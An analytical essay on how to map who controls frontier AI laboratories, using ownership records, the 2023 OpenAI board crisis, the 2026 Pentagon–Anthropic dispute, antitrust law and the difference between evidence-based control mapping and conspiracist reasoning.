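Britain still publishes its register, which covers anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who can appoint a majority of the board. A British version of Anthropic's trust would therefore have to appear in it, but four allied founders with 20% each might not.

Court records can contain information that no register collects, but they often become available late. In 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors had considered a merger with Anthropic just after dismissing Altman. An analyst mapping control of OpenAI at the time of the dismissal, in 2023, would not have had this testimony.

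### Funds, special-purpose vehicles and Chinese companies

In a typical venture capital fund, limited partners provide most of the money and a general partner decides how to invest it and how to vote the shares. A pension fund that supplies a tenth of the money therefore belongs in the economic layer, and the general partner belongs in the voting layer. Some large investors negotiate extra rights in side letters, which outsiders rarely see.

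A special-purpose vehicle is a company or partnership that exists to hold one investment. The laboratory's shareholder list shows only the vehicle, even if hundreds of people have put money into it. A vehicle that raises money privately in the United States usually files a notice with the amount and the number of investors, but not their names. One vehicle can also own part of another. Some stakes on offer may not be valid. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that transfers of its shares without its written consent were void, including sales through such vehicles.

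The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave outsiders an unusual view of these holdings. FTX owned part of Anthropic, and in March 2024 its administrators asked a court to approve the sale of most of the stake for $884 million. The filing named the buyers, the largest of which was ATIC Third International Investment Company. An analyst has to trace that company to Mubadala, a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi, because its name doesn't show the link.

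China's official company register usually names the current shareholders of a limited liability company. For a joint-stock company, it generally names only the founding shareholders, so later sales do not appear. A registered shareholder may also hold shares for someone else under a private agreement. For developers with a foreign parent, the best source is a prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, which describes the parent's shareholders and the contracts that give it control of the Chinese business. If there is no prospectus, the map should mark the foreign investors as "unknown" instead of attributing the whole company to the founder.

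City governments in China often invest through limited partnerships too. The general partner may be a private firm, so the team should check who runs each fund before recording a city as holding votes in the laboratory.

### Checking whether a result holds

Suppose a team wants to know which of two investors, P and Q, can block charter changes at more laboratories. A change needs two thirds of the votes, so anyone with more than a third can block it. The team finds these stakes:

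| Laboratory | P's votes | Q's votes | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 0 | Filing |
| 2 | 36% | 0 | Filing |
| 3 | 34% | 0 | Filing |
| 4 | 35% | 0 | Press report |
| 5 | 0 | 45% | Filing |
| 6 | 0 | 48% | Press report |

P can block changes at four laboratories and Q at two. If the team removes the two stakes that rest on press reports, the counts fall to three and one, and P still ranks first.

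It fails when the team varies the threshold. If charter changes need only 60% of the votes, an investor needs more than 40% to block one, so P has no blocking stake and Q has two. The team should look up the majority each laboratory actually requires, and if it can't, it should not name a leader.

The result could also depend on a dispute over which companies count as frontier developers. Including two more laboratories in which Q holds 45% would bring the score to four each.

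To test for missing ties, the team can simulate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Q has a hidden blocking stake in each of the first four laboratories. Q needs at least two of these to draw level, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5%.

If the chance of a hidden stake is 30%, the probability that Q catches up rises to 35%. This calculation treats the hidden stakes as independent, but a single nominee might hold all four. If there is a 10% chance that such a nominee exists, Q would catch up 10% of the time, twice as often as in the first calculation.

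These checks cannot correct a misreading of the sources, so two people should code the same documents separately. For instance, Clearinghouse reports that the dissenting judge in Anthropic's appeal argued that the company met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. That argument would support the majority, so the sentence is probably missing a "not". The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, says the Pentagon dropped Claude about two months after its late-August target, but the date it gives, 5 October, is just over one month after. A second reader who checked the original documents would probably catch both errors.

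Simple agreement between coders can look better than it is. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 ties as giving control, and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had marked ties at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

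A perfect score is 1. The ties that matter most are the 15 that at least one coder marked as control, and the coders agree on only five of them. The team should discuss the other ten and rewrite its definitions before coding any more ties.

Null models, which helped explain the clustering of shared directors, are most useful when the claim is about a whole network rather than a single company.

The team should also write down in advance what would count against its hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that cloud providers control when laboratories release models, a release that went ahead despite a provider's documented objection would count against it. Otherwise, the team could explain the release away by saying that the objection was not serious.

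### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. An analyst using this event as a test should draw the map as it stood the day before and compare what each layer implied with what happened.

The nonprofit's six directors held formal power: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. If all six took part, a majority needed four votes. Altman and Brockman would oppose the dismissal, so any one of the other four could have prevented it. All four supported it, and they removed Altman and Brockman from the board.

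Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote, and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days, it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

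Only four directors were left, so the other three could still outvote him after he changed his mind. They gave way anyway, because they would otherwise have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff.

| Layer on 16 November | Who could dismiss Altman? | Would the dismissal last? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment rights | Four of the six directors | Yes |
| Investors' economic rights | Not the investors | Yes, since investors had no vote |
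| Supply contracts | Not Microsoft | Doubtful, if Microsoft could continue the work elsewhere |
| Employment | Not the staff | Doubtful, if most of them would leave together |

The appointment layer correctly showed who could dismiss Altman but wrongly implied that he would stay dismissed. His return depended on two layers together. Microsoft's computing capacity and licence gave the employees another place to work, and their threat to leave made Microsoft's offer to hire them dangerous to the board. A map of only shares, directors and supply contracts would have left out the employees.

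Even a map that included employees could not have shown that they would act together. They had a financial reason to do so, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, and the board gave them little explanation for its decision. The outcome was not inevitable, since a board that explained itself better might have kept more of them on its side.

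The board's formal power still affected the terms of the settlement, because the old directors had to agree to it. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately return to their seats, and outside lawyers reviewed the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review. A map should therefore record the employees' power as strong leverage over a decision that legally belonged to the board.

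### The defence department and Anthropic

The dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic tests how much power a government gets from its contracts and how much from its legal authority.

The July 2025 agreement placed some restrictions on the department's use of Claude. That autumn the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

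Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The government had never applied it to an American company, according to Quartz (2026). Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began to comply with Trump's order within days. Invezz's *Anthropic to challenge Pentagon supply-chain risk designation in court* (2026) adds that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

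A map that weighted ties by money would have given the department little weight. Its contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. But Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect, and the government offered no evidence against this.

Most of that threat would have reached Anthropic through other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's three largest cloud suppliers, all sell cloud services to the military, so Hegseth's order, read literally, would have barred them from doing business with Anthropic. To show this danger, a map must include the suppliers' customers as well as Anthropic's own contracts. The formal designation that followed was narrower, and according to Invezz, Microsoft concluded that it could keep working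 with Anthropic on projects outside the department.

#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down the designation under one law, along with the ban on dealings with contractors, but noted that the department could still choose another supplier. A week later a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

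An appeals court in Washington did uphold the designation under the other law. It ruled 2–1 on 25 September, accepting the argument that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

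The courts also considered how much control Anthropic had over the military. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems, or see how the department used it. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two restrictions, which were only contract terms. The appeals court majority, however, stressed the risk that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it refused certain tasks.

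The two findings partly concern different decisions. Anthropic has no control over what a deployed model does, but it decides how to train the next one. The department can then test that model and reject it. A map with a single tie for "control over Claude" could not represent this.

#### How it ended

On 5 March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other models, and by early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal took about seven months because Claude was part of several systems.

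Stan reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact and that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones. Sankar has an interest in this claim, because his company sells the department a system that used Claude and promotes the ability to switch models. The dispute also affected the National Security Agency, parts of which lost access to a model they had begun to use for cybersecurity, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

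| Decision | Who prevailed | Source of power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models the military uses | Department | Choice of supplier |
| Whether Anthropic drops its two restrictions | Anthropic | Right to refuse a contract |
| Whether military contractors must cut all ties with Anthropic | Anthropic, so far | San Francisco ruling |
| Whether Anthropic may supply defence systems | Department, so far | Washington ruling |

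The legal dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

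The contract layer explains the practical outcome quite well. The department had other suppliers, and Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, so neither could force the other to accept its terms. But the contract layer contained no sign of the wider ban, which came from the government's claim to legal authority over other companies' dealings with Anthropic.

In a separate episode in June, the government used that authority without relying on any contract. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and that Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's permission was expected to bring them back by early July.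 A public body with no shares, votes or directors at Anthropic had kept two of its best models off the market for over two weeks, which no supplier or investor is on record as having done.

### How much can a few episodes prove?

One episode can refute a general rule. OpenAI's crisis shows that those who can appoint and dismiss a chief executive do not always get their way, and Anthropic's refusal shows that a powerful government customer cannot always dictate how it uses a model. The episodes also show that certain routes of influence exist, such as an offer of jobs from a supplier or an order to a company's business partners, but not how common those routes are.

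Two correct predictions are weak support for a method. A method that was right 22% of the time would still predict two events in a row correctly about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). To rule out an error rate above 5% by the same standard, a team would need 59 correct predictions in a row.

Having many layers makes chance successes more likely. Suppose a map has five layers and each predicts yes-or-no outcomes no better than a coin toss. The probability that at least one layer gets both of two events right is 1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76%, so an analyst who picks the successful layer afterwards will usually find one, even if the map is worthless. The explanations above have this problem, since everyone who writes about these episodes now knows how they turned out.

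Famous episodes are also unusual. Few people notice when a board replaces a chief executive without a revolt, or when a laboratory quietly accepts a customer's terms. Analysts who study only public fights will underestimate how often formal rights decide the outcome and will miss cases where one side gave in before a fight began.

Less dramatic decisions would provide more and better tests. A team could publish dated predictions about director elections, contract renewals, waivers of ownership caps and the release of restricted models, naming the layer behind each prediction. Cases where the layers lead to different predictions would be the most informative. An ordinary vote that Anthropic's founders win with their 50.1% would confirm little, because nobody doubts that they can win it. A more informative test would come if directors chosen by the trust held back a model that the founders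 and most employees wanted to release. The outcome would show whether appointment rights can withstand the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board.

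## How does mapping control differ from conspiracist reasoning?

Many of the facts on a map of control also appear in stories about secret plots. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic, Nvidia has invested in competing laboratories, and the same fund managers hold shares in most of the large suppliers. A conspiracist infers from such connections that the parties secretly coordinate, and treats contrary evidence as part of the plot. This method is faulty even when it happens to identify a real plot, and a careful investigator can still suspect a plot and be wrong.

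### What is wrong with conspiracy theories?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a war or a depression means finding the people who wanted and planned it. Popper accepted that people conspire, but he thought they seldom get what they planned, because actions have consequences that nobody intends. For example, a person who urgently wants to buy a house does not want prices to rise, but tends to raise them by entering the market.

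Charles Pigden replied in *Popper Revisited* (1995) that hardly anyone believes all social events are planned, so refuting that belief does not refute a claim that particular people planned a particular event. Popper's point still counts against the common inference that whoever profits from an outcome must have arranged it. Nvidia profits when laboratories race each other for chips, but the laboratories would have reasons to race without Nvidia's encouragement.

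According to Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), conspiracy theories usually start from "errant data", facts that the official account either does not explain or seems to contradict. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, people pointed to reports that federal agents with offices in the building had been absent that morning. Keeley gives such facts some weight, but not much. Witnesses make mistakes and coincidences happen, so even a true account will leave some reports unexplained.

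A failed search for evidence does not refute a conspiracy theory, since conspirators try to hide. Keeley therefore looks at how much distrust a theory requires. When the police, the courts and the press all investigate and find nothing, a believer has to conclude that they are part of the plot. Eventually the believer distrusts so many people and institutions that little basis remains for believing anything.

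The more people a plot involves, the harder it is to keep secret. If each participant has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, ten people have a 37% chance of keeping the secret for ten years (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a thousand have practically none. This argument is much weaker against plots that are small or brief, or in which most participants do not know the purpose of their work.

In *Conspiracy Theories* (2009), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule attributed belief in false conspiracy theories to a "crippled epistemology", meaning that believers hear from few sources, most of which agree with one another. Their most controversial proposal was "cognitive infiltration", in which government agents or their allies would join extremist groups and raise doubts there. Critics objected that officials who hid their identity to change people's opinions would be conspiring themselves, and would confirm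 the believers' suspicions if anyone found out.

In *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), Quassim Cassam distinguishes ordinary theories about conspiracies, such as a historian's account of the Gunpowder Plot, from Conspiracy Theories. The capitalised kind are speculative and amateurish, contradict the obvious account, and serve as political propaganda. Cassam thinks they are very unlikely to be true.

M R. X. Dentith rejects any such verdict on a whole class of theories. *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014) defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation that cites a conspiracy, and argues that people must judge each one on its evidence. One of Dentith's examples is the Moscow trials of the 1930s, in which Soviet courts convicted prominent Communists of plotting with Leon Trotsky. An inquiry led by the American philosopher John Dewey concluded that the trials were frame-ups. The official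 account was false, and those who alleged a conspiracy by the Soviet state were right.

Dentith's argument is stronger in practice, because we have to look at a new claim's evidence to tell whether it belongs in Cassam's category. Cassam's scepticism is still a sensible starting point. If most claims of some type have been false, the next one deserves a low initial probability, which good evidence can raise.

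The sociologist G. William Domhoff has argued for decades that the owners of large businesses dominate American politics, but he is sceptical of plots. In *There Are No Conspiracies* (2005), he objects that conspiracists imagine leaders far cleverer than real ones, and that secret plans in the United States tend to come out. Researchers like him study visible institutions, accept most of what powerful people say about their aims, and expect those people to lose sometimes. Domhoff's title goes too far, since companies regularly form secret price-fixing cartels. But anyone mapping control would do well to expect defeats, as he does. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of its general vote and still could not keep two models on sale when the government imposed export controls in June 2026.

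### From a tie to a plot

A documented tie is the start of an argument with several further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A has a tie to B | A filing, contract or list of directors | Two people or companies with the same name |
| A has access to B | Calendars, emails or minutes | Routine business |
| A influenced B | A decision that changed after the contact and that other causes do not explain | B already wanted to do it |
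| A and B coordinated | An invitation and its acceptance, or conduct that makes sense only if both take part | Both reacted to the same news |
| A and B secretly intended the result | Private records of the purpose and of efforts to hide it | Ordinary commercial confidentiality |

Even if every step is fairly plausible, the whole chain may not be. If each of the four steps after the tie has a 50% chance of being true given the one before, the chance that all four are true is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

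Proving control takes fewer steps when it rests on legal rights. Anthropic's charter gives its founders 50.1% of the general vote, which proves that they can decide such a vote even if nobody knows what they discussed beforehand. The steps matter most for informal ties, such as a shared investor, a former job or a grant.

Investigators found evidence for every step in the case of Apple and Google. The tie was Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and sat on Apple's board. Steve Jobs had access to Schmidt and emailed him in 2007 about Google's recruiters. Jobs also had influence, because Google's head of recruiting promised to dismiss the recruiter responsible within the hour. The US Justice Department found evidence of coordination in agreements among Apple, Google and other technology companies not to approach one another's employees, and it settled with six companies in 2010. In an email included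 in court records, Schmidt asked for the policy to be passed on verbally because he did not want "to create a paper trail". Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by their employees, without admitting wrongdoing.

Anyone who had alleged this in 2007 based on Schmidt's board seat would have been right, but the seat was poor evidence because many other companies shared directors at the time without making such agreements.

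### Why nearly everyone is connected

Diagrams of photographs, company logos and lines often look convincing because they connect people who seem to have nothing to do with one another, but such connections are hard to avoid among members of an elite.

Suppose an elite has 5,000 members, and each has documented ties to 50 others, such as fellow directors, co-investors and former colleagues. If the ties are random, any two members have a 39% chance of sharing at least one contact, and a chain of three ties connects practically every pair. Real networks are more clustered than random ones, which makes some paths longer, but an investigator can shorten them by counting more types of tie, such as shared universities or conferences.

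The same numbers show that a shared contact is weak evidence that a pair is secretly working together. Suppose that one in 1,000 pairs is doing so, and that all such pairs share a contact. Since 39% of the other pairs also share one, finding a shared contact raises the probability only from one in 1,000 to about one in 400. Finding a path of three ties hardly raises it.

A path also does not show that anything travels along it. In *An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem* (1969), Jeffrey Travers and Stanley Milgram asked 296 volunteers to get a document to a Massachusetts stockbroker by passing it only to people they knew personally. The 64 documents that arrived had gone through an average of about five intermediaries. The other 232 never arrived, although the volunteers had agreed to help and had nothing to hide. A plot that needed five people to pass on instructions in secret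 would presumably fail more often.

A connection diagram is better evidence when its author names the suspected ties before searching, counts how many comparable people have the same ties, and shows the ties that do not fit the suspected pattern. A diagram of one investor's links to three regulators is weak evidence until readers know how many such links rival investors have.

### How 147 firms came to own 40% of everything

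Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston calculated that 147 corporations held 38.37% of all network control, a sum of scores for potential control over transnational corporations' revenue. A 2011 magazine article reprinted by Pakistan Today turned this careful result into a claim that the network "runs the world" and that the 147 firms controlled 40% of the network's wealth.

*Researchers spotlight global corporate control*, an article by the European Union's research information service, CORDIS, repeats the word "wealth". Revenue is what customers pay a company in a year, while wealth is what its owners have after debts, so a supermarket chain can have high revenue and modest wealth. The article also equates the 147 companies with "the '1%'", a slogan about the richest people in a country. This turns a calculation about firms, many of which manage other people's savings, into a statement about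 rich individuals.

The core of 1,318 companies and the companies in which it owned stakes of any size earned about 79% of the transnational corporations' revenue. The CORDIS article also reported this as about 80% of the world's revenue, and said that the core owned most large manufacturers.

*How 147 companies control 40% of the global economy*, an article by Edwards in a Manchester student newspaper, overstates the study's finding most in its headline. The study covered only transnational corporations and the owners and companies linked to them. The text is more careful. It refers to "wealth in the network", reports the objection that fund managers may have little influence over companies whose shares they hold, and mentions doubts that 147 firms could sustain collusion. It also quotes Glattfelder, one of the study's authors, saying that less than 1% of the companies could control 40%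 of the network, so he helped to spread the shorthand.

The blogger sleuthfox claims that the study "vanished", perhaps because its implications "made people uncomfortable". This claim is errant data of the kind Keeley describes, and it is also false. An EU agency publicised the study, newspapers covered it, and two of its authors published a follow-up in 2019. Sleuthfox concedes that concentrated ownership does not prove coordination, but some commenters traced a supposed plot to Venetian nobles, royalty and the Jesuits.

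| Version | What the 147 firms hold | Main change of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vitali and colleagues | 38.37% of summed scores for potential control over corporations' revenue | None |
| CORDIS | 40% of "the network's wealth" | Revenue becomes wealth, and firms become the "1%" |
| Edwards, headline | 40% of "the global economy" | Transnational corporations become the whole economy |
| sleuthfox | 40% of the total wealth of 43,060 corporations | Limited publicity becomes a hint of suppression |
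| Comments on that post | Not stated | Shareholdings become a centuries-old plot |

None of these writers needed to invent a number. Readers can catch most such changes by asking what the percentage is a share of.

### Tales about hidden bankers

Stories about a few financiers who secretly run the world have a long antisemitic history. In 1846 a French pamphlet signed "Satan" claimed that Nathan Rothschild, a Jewish banker, had watched the Battle of Waterloo and raced to London to make a fortune from the news. Rothschild was not at the battle. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that first appeared in Russia in 1903, claimed to record a Jewish plan for world domination through banks, newspapers and revolutions. *The Times* of London showed in 1921 that the forger had copied much of it from an 1864 French satire about Napoleon III that had nothing to do with Jews.

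Even after the exposure, Henry Ford's newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, spread the story in the United States in the 1920s, and the Nazis used it to justify persecution and murder. Protestants led the three firms that Brandeis put at the centre of the money trust, yet Ford's newspaper blamed Jewish bankers, so the story was never a distorted reading of real financial networks. Popper had the *Protocols* in mind when he wrote that conspiracists put powerful groups in the place once held by the gods.

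People who map corporate control cannot prevent every misuse of their maps, but they can make misuse harder. They should leave out religion and ancestry, because neither gives anyone a vote or a contract. They should apply the same inclusion rule to everyone, so that a map does not name one family's 2% stake while leaving out larger holders. They should also use terms that describe what someone does, such as "fund manager" and "lender", rather than "the bankers", which can lead readers to imagine a single group with a shared purpose.

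### Can the shape of a story expose a false plot?

In *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative frameworks* (2020), Timothy Tangherlini and colleagues compared a real conspiracy, Bridgegate, with an invented one, Pizzagate. In Bridgegate, associates of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in September 2013 to punish a local mayor, and claimed the closures were part of a traffic study. Pizzagate was the false claim that leading Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. A believer fired a rifle inside the restaurant in December 2016 and found no captive children.

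The team collected roughly 17,500 online forum posts about Pizzagate and nearly 400 news reports about Bridgegate. Their program extracted the people, places, organisations and objects in each sentence, and the words that related them. For example, it would turn "Podesta emailed the restaurant" into two nodes, "Podesta" and "the restaurant", joined by the tie "emailed". It then merged different names for the same node, combined the ties from all the texts into one network, and searched for groups of closely connected nodes.

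The Bridgegate network stayed within New Jersey politics, where the participants had many ties to one another. Pizzagate joined several otherwise separate subjects, including Democratic politics, restaurants and satanism. Believers connected them by reading hidden meanings into emails published by WikiLeaks, such as a supposed code in the word "pizza". When Tangherlini and colleagues removed the ties that depended on WikiLeaks, the network split into separate parts. They also suggest that accounts of invented plots form quickly, while accounts of real ones grow slowly as investigators find new facts.

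The comparison has only two cases, and the team knew from the start which one was real. It also compares anonymous posts with edited news reports, so some of the differences may come from how people write in each. Real conspiracies can also connect distant subjects. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. Removing a few officials from a network of that story would split it in two.

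The shape of a network is a weak test of whether an account of AI companies is conspiracist, because these companies have real ties across finance, chips, energy and government. For a more useful test, an investigator can remove every tie that rests on interpretation and see whether contracts, filings and testimony still support the conclusion.

### What courts accept as proof of agreement

Competition lawyers have for decades had to work out whether companies that behave alike have agreed to do so. US law forbids agreements to restrain trade, but rivals often behave alike without one. If one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, the two may have made a deal, or the second owner may have seen the new price and chosen to match it.

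In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for about two decades to drive the Americans out of the market by selling at a loss. The Supreme Court found this implausible because the supposed conspirators had lost money for years with little prospect of recovering it. It held that plaintiffs who rely on ambiguous evidence need something that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the companies acted independently, and that they need stronger evidence when the alleged plot makes little economic sense.

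*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applies a similar idea at the start of a lawsuit, before plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Telephone customers had noticed that regional companies stayed out of one another's territories, and alleged that the companies had agreed to do so. The Court dismissed the case because parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy were not enough. Each company had its own reason to stay in its territory, so the complaint needed facts that made an agreement plausible.

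Lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". Common examples are private communications between rivals, a sudden change in behaviour, and actions that would cost a company money unless its rivals did the same. Courts can infer an agreement without a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors demanding minimum ticket prices, and each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them because each knew the plan required the others to join.

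This is a good working standard for maps of control, but a failed lawsuit does not prove innocence. Courts protect defendants from weak accusations, and under Twombly a judge can dismiss a case before anyone sees the documents that would prove it. A researcher without the power to demand documents should often conclude that coordination is unproven.

### Did AI companies agree to slow down?

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026, *Buist v. Anthropic*, tests this standard on the frontier developers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse the companies of agreeing to slow their development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The four want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

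The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on slowing AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said publicly the same day that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

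An agreement can break competition law even if the companies announce it. The legal question is whether the chief executives accepted a plan or only praised an idea. The plaintiffs' best precedent is *Interstate Circuit*, because Amodei invited all of his main rivals at once and each knew that the others were reading. But the cinema chain in that case had demanded specific minimum prices, which the distributors then wrote into their contracts with competing cinemas. A general statement that the industry should move more slowly does not specify who would delay which model, or for how long.

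In his response, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can read this as a promise to start coordinating at once, while OpenAI can read it as a promise to improve its own safety work. The July statement is weaker evidence of an agreement, because US law largely protects rivals who jointly petition the government. But it helps establish a motive, since a company that expects to lose customers by slowing down alone has a reason to want a deal.

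Anthropic's October filing also supports both sides. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. Such pacing makes sense only if rivals join in, but Anthropic's setting that condition suggests it did not think a binding agreement existed.

The subscribers have evidence of communications but not of parallel conduct, whereas plaintiffs in an ordinary cartel case can show the conduct and have to look for the communications. According to Artificial Analysis, Google was still releasing models at an increasing pace in November. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, but private plaintiffs who want compensation must show that it harmed them, and subscribers who keep receiving better models will find that hard.

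If the court found an agreement, the companies could not defend it just by arguing that competition is dangerous. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Joint safety standards that leave companies free to compete have a better chance in court. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law gives the companies more room for collective safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests.

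Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". But a company would also ask for permission if it feared that an agreement without it would be illegal.

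None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing, so Altman's earlier statement is the closest thing to a public defence. Defendants in such cases usually ask the judge to dismiss the complaint under Twombly before they answer its details. No jury has heard the claims, and the legal question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection. For now, a map should show a public invitation and public expressions of support, and mark the alleged agreement as disputed.

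According to Huamani, President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. Companies could want such rules without a secret plan, because some may believe that the danger is real and others may expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

### Safety funders and technology investors

Two groups in American AI policy accuse each other of capturing the government. Critics of AI regulation point to people who fund research and advocacy on AI risks, and critics of the technology industry point to investors who advise the president. Both accusations start from real ties, so they should meet the same standard.

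The main funder in the first case is Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which is largely financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that its money paid for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). Open Philanthropy has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

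These facts establish ties and access, but influence is harder to prove because an office that already worries about AI is more likely to ask for a fellow who shares its concerns. A better test would compare the change in an office's bills after the fellow arrived with the change at similar offices that had no fellow. The organisation that places the fellows denied that it promotes a particular policy. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which counts against the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush start-ups.

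The claim of a hidden commercial purpose also fits poorly with what happened to an earlier California bill. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, helped promote the bill in 2024 through its political arm. OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic asked for a weaker version before giving cautious support, and the governor vetoed it. Some companies may still hope to gain from regulation, but this is evidence against a network that acts on the laboratories' orders and always succeeds.

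The second case centers on Sacks. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through his firm, and linked 449 of them to AI. Sacks had publicly argued for looser limits on chip exports, and the administration relaxed several of those limits that year. He rejected the article, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the government's ethics rules and that public service had cost him money.

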